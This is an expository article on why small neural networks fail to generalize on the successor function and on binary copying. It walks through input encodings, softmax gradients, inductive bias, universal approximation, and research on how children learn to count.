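# Why small neural networks fit their training data and still fail on new inputs: the successor function and related tasks

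## What it means to fit the data and fail on a new input

A neural network is a computer program that learns a rule from examples. An experimenter gives it inputs paired with the correct outputs, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs match. The experimenter then tests it on inputs that were not among the examples. Researchers call success on these new inputs generalization.

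Small networks generalize badly or not at all on some very simple rules, such as the successor function, which takes a whole number N to N+1. In *Understanding the Countably Infinite*, Gupta and Varma (2023) trained a small network on most of the numbers from 0 to 98. The trained network gave the right successor for every number in its training set and for none of the numbers they had held out. The data contained no errors, and the rule has no exceptions. Why a network can get 46 and 48 right but 47 wrong depends largely on how 47 is represented in the input and on how training changes the weights, so those come first.

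### Units, weights and training

A network consists of units, each of which holds a number, its activity. In a multilayer perceptron, the plainest design, signals pass once through layers of units: an input layer, one or more hidden layers, an output layer. Every connection between two units has a weight. A hidden unit multiplies the activity of each unit in the layer below by the weight on the connection, adds up the products together with a constant of its own, and passes the total through a fixed curve, the activation function:

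h = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the activities below, the w's the weights, b the constant and σ the curve. A common curve is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into 0. Another is the sigmoid, which squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1. (Without some such bend, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer of weighted sums.)

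When the answer is one of a fixed list of options, such as the successors 1 to 99, the output layer has one unit per option, and a step called softmax turns their totals z into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₖ))

Totals of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities always add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others. The network's answer is the option with the highest probability.

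The weights start at small random values. Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones (with softmax, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct option). The usual method, gradient descent, calculates how fast the loss would rise if each weight grew a little. This rate is the slope of the loss for that weight, and the method moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch, and small networks often train for thousands of epochs.

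The slope for a weight is the activity of the unit where the connection starts multiplied by an error signal at the unit where it ends. If the starting unit has activity 0, the slope is 0 and the weight doesn't change. So if an input unit is 0 in every training example, the examples never change its outgoing weights, however long training lasts. Those weights keep their random starting values, or shrink towards 0 if the training procedure also shrinks all weights.

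Training accuracy is the share of training examples that the network gets right. Test accuracy is the same share for held-out inputs, which the experimenter kept out of training. A network fits the data when its training accuracy is at or near 100%. Gradient descent adjusts the weights using only the training examples. Test accuracy also depends on which inputs the experimenter holds out. Withholding a random fifth of the numbers and withholding all the odd ones are both fair tests, and the same network can pass one and fail the other.

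### Four ways to write 47

A network takes activities as input, so its designer must choose how to represent a number as a set of activities. Here are four common encodings, with 48 alongside for comparison.

| Encoding | Input units | 47 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot, for 0 to 98 | 99 | unit "47" at 1, the other 98 at 0 | unit "48" at 1, the other 98 at 0 |
| Place-value (tens, then ones) | 20 | 0000100000 0000000100 | 0000100000 0000000010 |
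| Binary, seven digits | 7 | 0101111 | 0110000 |
| Plain number | 1 | 47 (or scaled, say 0.47) | 48 (or 0.48) |

In the one-hot code, which older papers call "localist", 47 shares no active unit with 48 and is as far from 48 as from 3, so the code does not put the numbers in order. The place-value code gives 47 and 48 the same tens unit. Binary is a distributed encoding, one in which each item is a pattern over units that it shares with other items. In binary, 47 and 48 differ in five of the seven digits, while 47 and 15 (0001111) differ in one, so closeness in the code does not match closeness in value. Only the plain number has the order and spacing that a person has in mind.

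### Four ways to be new

An input's value may lie outside the trained range. *SURFACEBENCH* (2025) is a benchmark for methods that recover the equation of a surface from sample points. The methods fit points with coordinates between −5 and 5 and are then tested on points with coordinates from −10 to −5 and from 5 to 10. Methods that do well inside the trained range often do much worse outside it. The input unit was already active during training, but its activity is now larger, and the output depends on how the learned curve happens to continue.

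A new input may also switch on a unit that was 0 throughout training. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) describes a network that learns to copy binary numbers ending in 0 and is then given one ending in 1. The weights leaving the unit for the last digit have not been trained.

An input can also be new because it combines familiar units in an unfamiliar way. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes networks that had been trained on the word "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence and often made errors when it appeared as the object. All the weights involved have been trained, but never on this combination, so success depends on whether what the network learned about each part carries over.

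A new input can also be longer than any in the training data. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of training on sequences of up to 16 symbols and testing on sequences of 100. A multilayer perceptron with a fixed input layer cannot accept the extra symbols. Networks that can accept them must repeat their steps more times than they did in training, or handle positions they were not trained on.

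Which of these applies depends on the encoding as much as on the number. If training covers 0 to 98 except for 47, then in one-hot form 47 is a unit that was never active during training. In place-value form it is a new combination of a familiar 4 and a familiar 7. In binary it is also a new combination, since each of the seven digits has often been 0 and often been 1. As a plain number it sits between 46 and 48 and is hardly new. For 120, the one-hot network has no unit and the place-value network has no hundreds digit. In binary 120 is 1111000, which is again only a new combination, but as a plain number it lies well outside the trained range.

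The literature calls all of this "extrapolation" or "out-of-distribution generalization", but uses the terms inconsistently. *Tropical Attention* (2025) names longer sequences and larger values separately but counts both as out-of-distribution. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) treats new combinations as one type of out-of-distribution input. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) instead calls a new order of known letters "compositional" and uses "out of distribution" for inputs that contain a new letter. In *Logical Tasks for Measuring Extrapolation and Rule Comprehension*, Fujisawa and Kanai (2022) acknowledge that the meaning of "extrapolation" remains ambiguous. In arithmetic, they use it for numbers with more digits than those in training.

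Strict definitions don't separate the cases either. *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) defines out-of-distribution inputs as those that come from a different probability distribution than the training inputs. If the withheld numbers are chosen at random, 47 comes from the same distribution as the rest and is not out-of-distribution in any interesting sense, yet for a one-hot network it is about as different from the training inputs as an input can be. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) defines extrapolation as prediction outside the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Each code made of 0s and 1s is a corner of a cube, and no corner lies in the convex hull of the others, so every held-out one-hot, place-value or binary input counts as extrapolation, including the ones that networks get right. It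 is safer to ask each time which units were active in training, and how.

### Many rules fit the same examples

Even a perfect fit leaves the rule open. Suppose training covers only the pairs 1→2, 2→3 and 3→4.

| N | N+1 | N+1+(N−1)(N−2)(N−3) | N+1, but never above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 (training) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 (training) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 (held out) | 5 | 11 | 4 |
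| 5 (held out) | 6 | 30 | 4 |

Multiplying the product in the third column by 2, or by any other number, gives another rule that fits, so there are infinitely many. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses the same method on the rule f(x) = x, and also counts the rules for finite cases. With n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m training examples, exactly k^(n−m) rules agree with the examples, and at any held-out input, equally many of them give each of the k answers. For 99 inputs, 99 outputs and 79 training pairs, that makes 99²⁰, or about 8 × 10³⁹ rules, one of which is the successor function. A learner that treated them all alike would do no better than guessing, getting 1 held-out number in 99 right on average.

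To a person, N+1 is simpler than other rules that fit the same data, but "simpler" is hard to define without assuming the answer. Ebtekar and colleagues work with numbers that wrap round after 18, and place f(x) = x among the 361 straight-line rules of the form a₁x + a₀. The rule x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) agrees with it at 4, 8 and 11, and belongs to another set of exactly 361 rules, the cubics that share its two leading terms. Standard learning theory supports using a small set of candidate rules, because a good fit is then less likely to be luck, but it doesn't determine which small set to use. A preference for low powers of x picks the right rule here but does very badly on "round down to the nearest ten", which is also simple to a person.

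*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) connects machine learning with an argument by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is "grue" if it is green before some time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined before t supports "emeralds are grue" just as well as "emeralds are green". W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped people to notice green and ignore grue. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why creatures selected on past cases should be right about new ones. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each wired with one rule, in which only those that answer 4, 8 and 11 correctly survive. If the population started with all possible rules in equal numbers, the survivors do no better than chance on the next input, so they can do better only if some rules were more common than others from the start.

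That tilt is the inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the training data equally well. Later writers usually credit a 1980 paper by Mitchell with the point that a learner needs such a bias. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) points out that "bias" here means only choosing somehow among the rules that the data allow, and at least one of these choices is wrong at every new point. A given learner may therefore well have a bad bias.

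*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) lists the architecture, the training algorithm and the handling of the training data as sources of a network's inductive bias. The input encoding is another. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026), Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers to compute sin(x) for x between −π and π, and tested it between π and 3π. With x as the input, the relative error was 0.3% inside the trained range and 156% outside. With sin x and cos x as the inputs, it was 0.3% in both. The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because one of the two inputs is the answer. It still shows that networks with the same training error can differ greatly outside the trained range. Here the difference came from the experimenters' knowledge that the function repeats, which they built into the encoding. Fujisawa and Kanai worry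 about this sort of help, because when people build a bias closely around one task, they have partly solved the task themselves.

### What universal approximation leaves open

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that for any continuous function f on the unit cube [0,1]ⁿ and any tolerance ε above 0, some network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units has an output G(x) satisfying |G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in the cube. People sometimes refer to this theorem when they hear that a network cannot extrapolate and reply that networks are "universal approximators". Cybenko set no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights. He wrote that "we have focused only on existence", and suspected that most problems would need astronomical numbers of units.

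The proof puts no constraint on G outside the cube, and later textbook versions, such as the one in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), also keep to closed and bounded regions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that approximation over the whole space cannot usually be expected without conditions on how the function grows. For example, the successor function on plain numbers, N+1, grows forever, but a finite sum of sigmoids never exceeds some fixed ceiling, so no such network stays close to the function for all N. A single ReLU unit computes it exactly for every N from 0 up, by passing N through unchanged and adding 1.

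Mathematicians have since extended the results beyond bounded regions. *Universal approximation results for neural networks with non-polynomial activation function* (2024) does so for certain weighted spaces of functions, and *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning* (2024) bounds the error outside the unit cube by an amount that depends on the distance from the cube. That bound holds for a network that the mathematicians construct, so it may not hold for one that gradient descent finds.

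The missing 47, though, is within the region that Cybenko's theorem covers, because its one-hot code is a corner of the cube [0,1]⁹⁹. But the theorem holds for every continuous function on that cube, including one that agrees with the successor function on all the training pairs and sends 47 to 12, so it gives no reason to expect a trained network to compute one rather than the other. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a polemic against the more ambitious claims for AI, is at least right that capacity is not the bottleneck and that the theorem establishes only capacity. Marcus, though critical of the universal-approximation reply, grants it too much when he writes that such theorems guarantee that a network can learn its training examples. They guarantee that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will reach them.

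Weights that compute the one-hot successor function are easy to write by hand. In a network without a hidden layer, the weight from each input unit N to output unit N+1 is a large positive number, and all the others are 0. But if 47 is never an input during training, input unit 47 is always at 0, so gradient descent never changes the weight from it to output unit 48.

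## Learning the successor function from number pairs

In the network without a hidden layer, omitting one number leaves one weight untrained. Gupta and Varma's one-hot network has a hidden layer, and they held out about 20 numbers at a time. They were studying how children come to know that every number has a next one. They call the successor function over a fixed range "a trivial problem for a neural network", which is true as far as fitting the training data goes.

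The data set is the 99 pairs (N, N+1) for N from 0 to 98. It stops there because the best counters in a study of four- to seven-year-olds reached 99.5 on average. Each run used a new random split, with 79 pairs (80%) for training and the other 20 for testing. Two kinds of network were each trained 25 times, with the weights updated after every example.

| | One-hot network | Place-value network |
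|---|---|---|
| Input units | 99 | 20 (ten for the tens, ten for the ones) |
| Hidden layers | one, of 8 units | three, of 8 units each |
| Output units | 99, with softmax | 20, each with its own sigmoid |
| Epochs | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Training accuracy | 100% | 93% |
| Test accuracy | 0% | 24% |

The one-hot network represents a young child who has memorized the number words as a list, and the place-value network represents an older child who has noticed how the words are built. Gupta and Varma (2022) described only the one-hot network in *Learning to count*. They added the place-value network in *Neural Network Models of Becoming a Cardinal Principle Knower* (2023), and their 2024 revision of that paper reports the same accuracies.

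The one-hot network scored 0% in all 25 runs, getting about 500 held-out questions wrong in total. A network that picked at random from the 99 answers would get about five of them right, and would miss all 500 less than 1% of the time. The one-hot network therefore does worse than guessing, so something in the training must make it less likely to give the right answers.

### Why the one-hot score is below chance

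Part of the explanation is the untrained weights on the input side, which Marcus had already pointed to in networks that copy binary numbers. When a held-out unit such as 47 is switched on, each hidden unit receives a weight still at its random starting value, plus its own constant. The resulting hidden activity is unrelated to 47's place in the number sequence. The network would effectively be guessing, which would explain a score of about 1%.

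The rest happens on the output side. Each number is the successor of only one other number, so taking out the pair 47→48 also takes out the only example whose answer is 48. Output unit 48 is then never the target. With softmax and its usual loss, the slope for the total at output unit i is

pᵢ − yᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the network gives to answer i, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other. (Gupta and Varma used a loss called KL divergence, which comes to the same thing when the target is one-hot.) For unit 48, y is 0 in every training example, so the slope is always p₄₈, which is positive. With a step size of η, gradient descent changes the weight into unit 48 from a hidden unit with activity hⱼ by −η·p₄₈·hⱼ, and the constant of unit 48 by −η·p₄₈. If hidden activities are never negative, none of these changes can ever be upward.

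In this worked example, the inputs are 0 to 4, the answers are 1 to 5, and the pair 2→3 is missing. To keep the arithmetic short, the network has no hidden layer, all weights and constants start at 0, and the step size is 1. Each answer therefore starts with a probability of 0.2. The pair 0→1 gives slopes of −0.8 for output 1 and +0.2 for the others, so the constant of output 1 goes up by 0.8 and the other constants go down by 0.2. The weights leaving input 0 change by the same amounts, but they have no effect when another input is on. The table shows the constants of the five outputs through one epoch.

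| After training on | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0→1 | 0.80 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 1→2 | 0.40 | 0.65 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| 3→4 | 0.13 | 0.30 | −0.48 | 0.52 | −0.48 |
| 4→5 | −0.08 | 0.05 | −0.59 | 0.21 | 0.41 |

Every output except 3 has gone up once, and output 3 has gone down four times. The weights from the held-out input 2 are still 0, so when it is switched on, the totals are just the constants in the last row. Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.17, 0.20, 0.11, 0.23 and 0.29 for outputs 1 to 5. The network answers 5 only because 4→5 came last. The probability of the right answer, 3, has dropped from 0.20 to 0.11 and is now the lowest. With more epochs it falls more slowly, because p₃ gets smaller, but it never recovers.

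A network with a hidden layer fails in the same way. In each example the slopes pᵢ − yᵢ add up to 0 over all the outputs, so whatever total the never-target outputs lose, the others gain. For any fixed pattern of hidden activity, including the one that the held-out 47 produces, the totals that the output weights give fall over training for the 20 never-target outputs and rise on average for the other 79. Gupta and Varma's networks took nearly 200,000 such steps (2,500 epochs of 79 examples), which should be enough to outweigh the small random differences at the start. The network's answer to a held-out number is therefore one of the 79 trained outputs. All 79 are wrong, because the right answers to the held-out inputs are the 20 outputs that training has pushed down.

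The argument depends on small starting weights, hidden activities that are never negative, and a one-to-one rule. The rule must be one-to-one because if two inputs shared an answer, training on one could also train the output unit for the other. ReLU, sigmoids and softmax never give negative activities, but Gupta and Varma tried several activation functions and do not state which one they used in the hidden layer of the final one-hot network. One candidate, SiLU, is a smooth function similar to ReLU that dips slightly below 0. With SiLU, a training step on one example could in principle raise the total of unit 48 for another input, but only if the two inputs produced strongly opposed hidden patterns. The number of epochs or hidden layers hardly matters, because the argument concerns only the last set of weights.

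### How much of the failure belongs to the encoding

In the five-number example, only one answer is unused. Anyone who makes the mild assumption that each answer belongs to exactly one input can work out from the training pairs that 2 goes with 3, without knowing anything about numbers. The network ranks 3 last, so the failure in this small case is due entirely to the network rather than the training data.

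With 20 missing pairs, elimination leaves 20 inputs and 20 unused answers, which can be matched in 20! ways, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. One of these matchings is the successor function, and nothing in the one-hot code distinguishes it from the others. Suppose 47 and 72 are both among the missing inputs, and somebody swaps the labels on output units 48 and 73. The right answers to the test change, but the training examples stay the same because neither unit is the answer in any of them. No method that works from the one-hot pairs alone can therefore be right under both labellings.

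Random matching gets one pair right on average, however many pairs there are. With 20 pairs, each has a 1 in 20 chance, so a learner can expect at most 5% from this code unless it already knows the order of the units. The network accounts for the drop from 5% to 0%. The other 95 points are lost because the input lacks the information needed to earn them.

The training pairs 45→46 and 46→47 form a chain only for a learner that knows input unit 46 and output unit 46 stand for the same number, and nothing in a multilayer perceptron connects the two units. Even this knowledge would not be enough to recover pairs left out of training. Removing 20 pairs cuts the chain from 0 to 99 into 21 pieces. The piece containing 0 goes first and the piece containing 99 goes last, but the other 19 can go in any order, which leaves 19! possible chains, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁷.

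People find the task easy because they never face it in this form. Both the written "47" and the spoken "forty-seven" show them the tens and the units separately.

Gupta and Varma nevertheless conclude that the one-hot network learned "a continuous and approximate notion of number". This is hard to square with the argument above, and the evidence for it is weaker than it seems. They fitted a straight line between correct and predicted successors and got an R² of 0.986, where 1 would be a perfect line. But the line covers trained and held-out numbers together. Suppose each point is an average over the 25 runs. A given number is in the training set in about 80% of runs, and then the prediction is exact. In the remaining runs the prediction is some unrelated answer, averaging near 50. The average prediction is then

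0.8 × (correct successor) + 0.2 × 50

which is a nearly perfect straight line, produced by a network that knows nothing beyond its training pairs. Solved for the correct successor, it has a slope of 1.25 and an intercept of −12.5. The reported slope is 1.24 and the reported intercept −11.04. (The match requires the correct successor to be on the vertical axis, while the paper describes it as the independent variable. With the axes as described, the slope should have been about 0.8.)

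The other evidence is the similarity between hidden patterns. Each input produces eight hidden activities, and cosine similarity compares the proportions of two such patterns. It is 1 if the proportions are the same and 0 if the patterns have no active unit in common. A number and its successor had an average similarity of 0.654. This needn't reflect any learned order, because patterns without negative values nearly always overlap. If all eight activities were random numbers between 0 and 1, the average would be about 0.75. The 2022 abstract reports similarities of 0.77 when N was in the training set and 0.79 when it wasn't. The weights leaving a held-out N are untrained, so the 0.79 can't be a sign that the network has learned where N belongs.

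Symmetry also suggests that after training, 47 will on average be no more similar to 48 than to 12, unless the examples came in numerical order. The starting weights are random, so no input unit begins systematically closer to one unit than to another, and for this network successor pairs are equivalent to any other one-to-one matching of 99 inputs with 99 outputs. Comparing neighbours with distant numbers would test this prediction directly, but Gupta and Varma report similarities only for neighbours.

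### What place value makes recoverable

In the place-value code, a held-out 47 is only a new combination of familiar digits. About seven of the nine other numbers ending in 7 will be in the training set, and pairs such as 37→38 and 57→58 show that a 7 in the ones place becomes an 8, whatever the tens digit. About six of the other eight numbers from 40 to 48 will be in the set too, and pairs such as 42→43 show that a 4 in the tens place stays a 4. Together, these two rules give 48. The output units for a 4 in the tens place and an 8 in the ones place have also been trained, because both have been targets in other examples.

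The code does not help with the tens digit when the missing number ends in 9. If 49 is missing, the other numbers ending in 9 still show that the ones digit becomes 0. But 49→50 is the only pair in which the tens digit changes from 4 to 5, and because each digit is itself one-hot, nothing in the code marks 5 as coming after 4. This is the one-hot network's problem on a smaller scale. Only nine of the 99 inputs cross a tens boundary, however, so a network that had learned everything else should score about 91%.

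Gupta and Varma's place-value network scored 24%, which is clearly better than chance and better than the roughly 10% it would have scored by always getting the ones digit right and guessing the tens digit. If the two digits were right equally often and independently, each would be right about half the time. So the network had learned some of the digit structure, but much less than the place-value code contained. Nobody seems to have established why, and what follows is conjecture.

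The tens digit is a harder problem than the ones digit. The ones digit of the answer depends only on the ones digit of the input, so direct weights from input to output would do. Now consider the tens output unit 5. It has to be on for 53 and 49, and off for 59 and 43. Suppose it received only a direct weighted sum, with w₅ and w₄ for the tens digits, v₃ and v₉ for the ones digits and a constant c:

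- 53 is on: w₅ + v₃ + c > 0
- 49 is on: w₄ + v₉ + c > 0
- 59 is off: w₅ + v₉ + c < 0
- 43 is off: w₄ + v₃ + c < 0

The two sums that should be positive add up to w₅ + w₄ + v₃ + v₉ + 2c, and so do the two that should be negative. No weights can therefore satisfy all four conditions, and the network has to build the tens digit from combinations in its hidden layers, which takes longer and gives it more ways to go wrong. Results in the appendix to the first full version of Gupta and Varma's paper fit this explanation. In one simulation, numbers with the same ones digit had formed clusters in the last hidden layer by 2,000 epochs. In another, an orderly arrangement by tens digit appeared only after 4,000 of the 5,000 epochs. This evidence is suggestive at best, since it comes from one simulation for each digit position.

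A second possible reason is that the network memorized the training pairs. It has 492 adjustable weights and constants, and only 79 examples to fit. Both digits pass through the same eight units in each of three layers, and the loss does not favor keeping them separate, so a weight change that fixes the answer for 63 may shift both digits for other numbers. The training accuracy of 93% also suggests memorization. The network still got five or six training pairs wrong at the end, and we would not expect a network that computed the digits by rule to miss those particular pairs.

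If anything, the 24% overstates how well the design works. Gupta and Varma searched over layers, activation functions and learning rates and chose partly by overall accuracy, without holding out a separate set of pairs for that choice. They also point out that the two networks do "formally different" tasks. The one-hot network chooses one of 99 options, while the place-value network switches on two of 20 units. The place-value network also had more layers and trained for twice as many epochs, so the encoding may not explain all of the 24-point difference. These differences matter less for the 0%, because more layers or epochs would not have raised it.

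Both scores are for numbers inside the range. Neither network can represent 100 as an answer, so the experiment can't show whether either has learned anything about an infinite set of numbers, even though the revised title includes the phrase "countably infinite". Gupta and Varma said they were exploring recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, to count first to 100 and then beyond. They do not seem to have published the results.

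### Tens boundaries inside the network

A person who knows place value treats 46→47 and 49→50 differently, because one digit changes in the first case and two in the second. Gupta and Varma looked for the same difference in each network's last hidden layer. They found none in the one-hot network, as the symmetry argument predicts. The average similarity between a number and its successor was 0.652 across a tens boundary and 0.654 elsewhere. In the place-value network, the averages were 0.652 and 0.742, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.004).

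They infer that the place-value network "found it useful" to represent place value internally. But some of the drop comes from the input code. The inputs 46 and 47 share an active unit, the 4 in the tens group, while 49 and 50 share none. Random weights would probably pass some of that difference on to the hidden layers before any training. Running the same measurement on untrained networks would show how much training added.

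They also used multidimensional scaling, which takes the eight activities for each number and places the numbers on a flat map so that distances on the map match the original distances as closely as possible. On each map they drew an arrow from every number ending in 9 to its successor. If crossing a boundary were always the same operation, all the arrows would point the same way. The spread of their directions was 0.99 radians (57 degrees) for the one-hot network and 0.55 radians (31 degrees) for the place-value network. The place-value runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.45 radians around that average, so some must have had arrows pointing in similar directions and others hardly any pattern. The arrows were also nearly four times as long in the place-value network, but this comparison is less informative because ReLU activities have no upper limit and the two networks may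 not share a scale.

The tidy maps are the basis for describing a step across a tens boundary as adding a fixed vector. That description may be accurate in the good runs, but the test accuracy is only 24%. A hidden layer can arrange trained numbers neatly by digit while the network gets most new combinations wrong.

### Adding the numbers in stages

Children don't encounter all the numbers at once, so Gupta and Varma also trained the place-value network in stages, a procedure known as curriculum learning. For the first 1,000 epochs, they used only the inputs 0 to 19. They added the next 20 numbers every 1,000 epochs until the fifth stage covered everything up to 98, then trained the network for another 1,000 epochs on the full set. They repeated this 25 times.

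The network did best on the small numbers and mostly kept improving on them as larger ones were added, with occasional dips. For answers from 81 to 99, the correlation between the correct successor and the average prediction stayed low, even after the extra epochs. Unlike the 0% and 24% results, this was a failure to fit the training data, since the network had trained on these numbers in the last two stages.

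Gupta and Varma suggest that to learn one range well, a network may also need to learn the range above it, or need a different architecture. Their own main runs are evidence against the need for higher numbers, because the same kind of network fitted 93% of its training pairs from the whole range without training on anything above 99.

There are two simpler explanations. The first is that the inputs 80 to 98 had too little training. They had 2,000 epochs, compared with 6,000 for the inputs 0 to 19 and 5,000 for all inputs in the main runs, and 2,000 may be too few if the tens digit takes around 4,000 epochs to learn. The second is the mechanism that made the one-hot network fail. The tens output unit 9 is never a target in the first 4,000 epochs. A sigmoid output with cross-entropy loss has the same slope, p − y, so training pushes the unit's output toward 0 throughout those epochs, and the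 fifth stage must first undo this. Longer final stages would help show whether either explanation is right.

### When children generalize the rule

The choice of 99 is based on Cheung, Rubenson and Barner (2016), *To infinity and beyond*. They tested 100 children aged four to seven and found that children were about five and a half or six before they could give the successor of every number they could count to and knew that every number has a successor. By then they had been counting sets of objects correctly for roughly two years. So children, too, use the count list correctly for a long time before they have the general rule.

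For part of that time their knowledge looks like a lookup table. *Starting small* describes children who know that adding one to five gives six but fail to infer that adding one to twenty-five gives twenty-six, although they say both words in the right order when they count aloud. These children have heard "twenty-five, twenty-six" many times, whereas the one-hot network was never trained on its held-out pairs. Both give the right successor for some numbers and not for others, but the causes may differ.

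Children may get past this stage by using the structure of the number words. *Do children use language structure to discover the recursive rules of counting?* (Schneider, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) reviews evidence that English-speaking children who count as high as they can often stop at 29 or 39. A child reciting a memorized list should be as likely to stop at 25. Stopping at 29 makes sense if the child is combining "twenty" with the words from one to nine and doesn't know the next decade word. The place-value code has its gap at the same point, since only the pair (29, 30) shows which tens digit follows a 2.

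Languages also differ in how clearly their number words show the base-ten structure, which comes close to a natural experiment on encodings. In Cantonese, 25 is "two-ten-five". Hindi has *do* for 2 and *pachās* for 50, but 52 is *bāvan*, and many other number words up to 100 are similarly irregular. Hindi is still far from a one-hot code, because related words share sounds. Schneider and colleagues found weaker counting and knowledge of successors among children learning Hindi and Gujarati than among those learning Cantonese, Slovenian or English, but these children also lived in different countries with different schools.

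Maheshwari, Sullivan and Barner (2026), in *Counting without end*, removed much of that difference by testing 240 children in and around Delhi who all followed the same mathematics curriculum. Half had learned to count in English and half in Hindi. The English group counted higher and understood successor relations better, even though it was about six months younger on average. The same share of each group believed that numbers never end. Clearer number words seem to help children understand the step from one number to the next, but the belief that numbers never end may have another source.

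Children can also work out what follows a number word they have never heard, which the place-value network cannot do. Sullivan, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Do Preschoolers Use Rules to Represent Their Count List?*, told 86 children aged three to six about a language that counts "eighteen, nineteen, blicky", and then asked what comes after "blicky-seven". The children were right 42.5% of the time on invented numbers and 47.1% of the time on English ones, although more than half of them could not count to 20. About a fifth never gave a correct answer with an invented word, and the children as a group did badly when asked what comes after "blicky" alone, with no unit to show how the words combine. For English numbers beyond their own counting range, they were right 30% of the time.

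These percentages shouldn't be compared with the network's 24%, because the children had years of experience with English and the network started from random weights. But the invented words do show a difference in kind. A child who answers "blicky-eight" repeats the unfamiliar word unchanged and counts on from seven to eight. For the place-value network, "blicky" would be an eleventh unit in the tens group. Its outgoing weights would be untrained and the matching output unit would never have been a target, so the network would have no way to copy the new word to its output.

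## Copying binary numbers after training on even ones only

A child who answers "blicky-eight" copies a word she has only just heard. Copying is a simpler rule than adding one, because the output is the same as the input. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) tested whether a multilayer perceptron could learn to copy.

Marcus's network had ten input units and ten output units, one of each per digit of a ten-digit binary number, and ten hidden units. It learned to copy all 1,024 such numbers when trained on all of them. Marcus then trained it only on the even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, and tested it on odd ones. It put a 0 at the end of these too, so 1111111111 came out as 1111111110. He varied the learning rate, the number of hidden units, the number of hidden layers and the order of the examples, but the network never learned to copy odd numbers. He gives no accuracy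 figures and does not list the sizes he tried. When he informally showed adults a five-digit version, they consistently expected 11111 to give 11111.

Copying the number exactly and copying it with the last digit set to 0 both fit the training examples. The network's answers follow the rule "if x is even, answer x; if x is odd, answer x − 1". Marcus gives this as an example of a rule that a fully general learner would have to be able to learn. He calls the network's response "a perfectly reasonable induction", since the last output digit was 0 in every example. He objects that people don't generalize this way, so the network is a poor model of them.

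### How 1111 becomes 1110

In a later essay, Marcus uses a four-digit version with the training inputs 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100. The smallest network that can learn these has no hidden layer and no constants. Each of its four outputs is a weighted sum of the four inputs, and an output above 0.5 counts as a 1.

The examples determine 12 of the 16 weights. For the network to copy 1000, the weights leaving input 1 must be 1, 0, 0 and 0. The inputs 0100 and 0010 determine the weights leaving inputs 2 and 3 in the same way. Input 4 is 0 in every example, so its weights keep their random starting values. The last row of this table shows some typical values.

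| Weight from | to output 1 | to output 2 | to output 3 | to output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 4 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

For the input 1110, which is also new, the network adds the first three rows and outputs 1, 1, 1 and 0, which is a correct copy. For 1111 it also adds the last row, and the outputs are 1.05, 0.90, 1.02 and 0.08, which round to 1110. To copy the last digit, the network would need a weight above 0.5 from the last input to the last output, but that weight is 0.08.

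Marcus's 1998 networks had sigmoid outputs, so training also pushed the last output toward 0, as it did output unit 48 in the one-hot successor network. Adding hidden units or layers changes the signals that reach the last output, but its target is still 0 in every training example.

### The training space

To describe such cases in general, Marcus treats each possible setting of an input unit as a feature value, such as "last digit 0" or "last digit 1". The training space contains every input whose feature values all occurred in training. With the four examples above, it consists of the eight even numbers from 0000 to 1110. The network was trained on four of them, and the other four are new combinations of familiar values. All eight odd numbers are outside the training space.

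The training space is a more useful boundary than the convex hull, which puts 1110 and 1111 on the same side. It also separates the two successor networks, because a held-out 47 is outside the training space in the one-hot code and inside it in the place-value code. Marcus claims that networks always fail outside the training space. He accepts that they sometimes fail inside it too, as the place-value network's 24% showed.

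He gives two reasons. The first, which he calls input independence, is that an input unit at 0 learns nothing from what happens at the other input units. The second is output independence. In his networks, each training example changes the weight into output unit j from a unit with activity a by

η · (tⱼ − oⱼ) · oⱼ(1 − oⱼ) · a

where η is the step size, tⱼ the target for that output and oⱼ its actual activity. No other output's target appears in the formula. Nine outputs can learn to copy their digits perfectly without teaching the tenth to copy its own. Marcus expects the same with words. A network that has learned "an X is an X" for 999 words will, he argues, fail on the thousandth.

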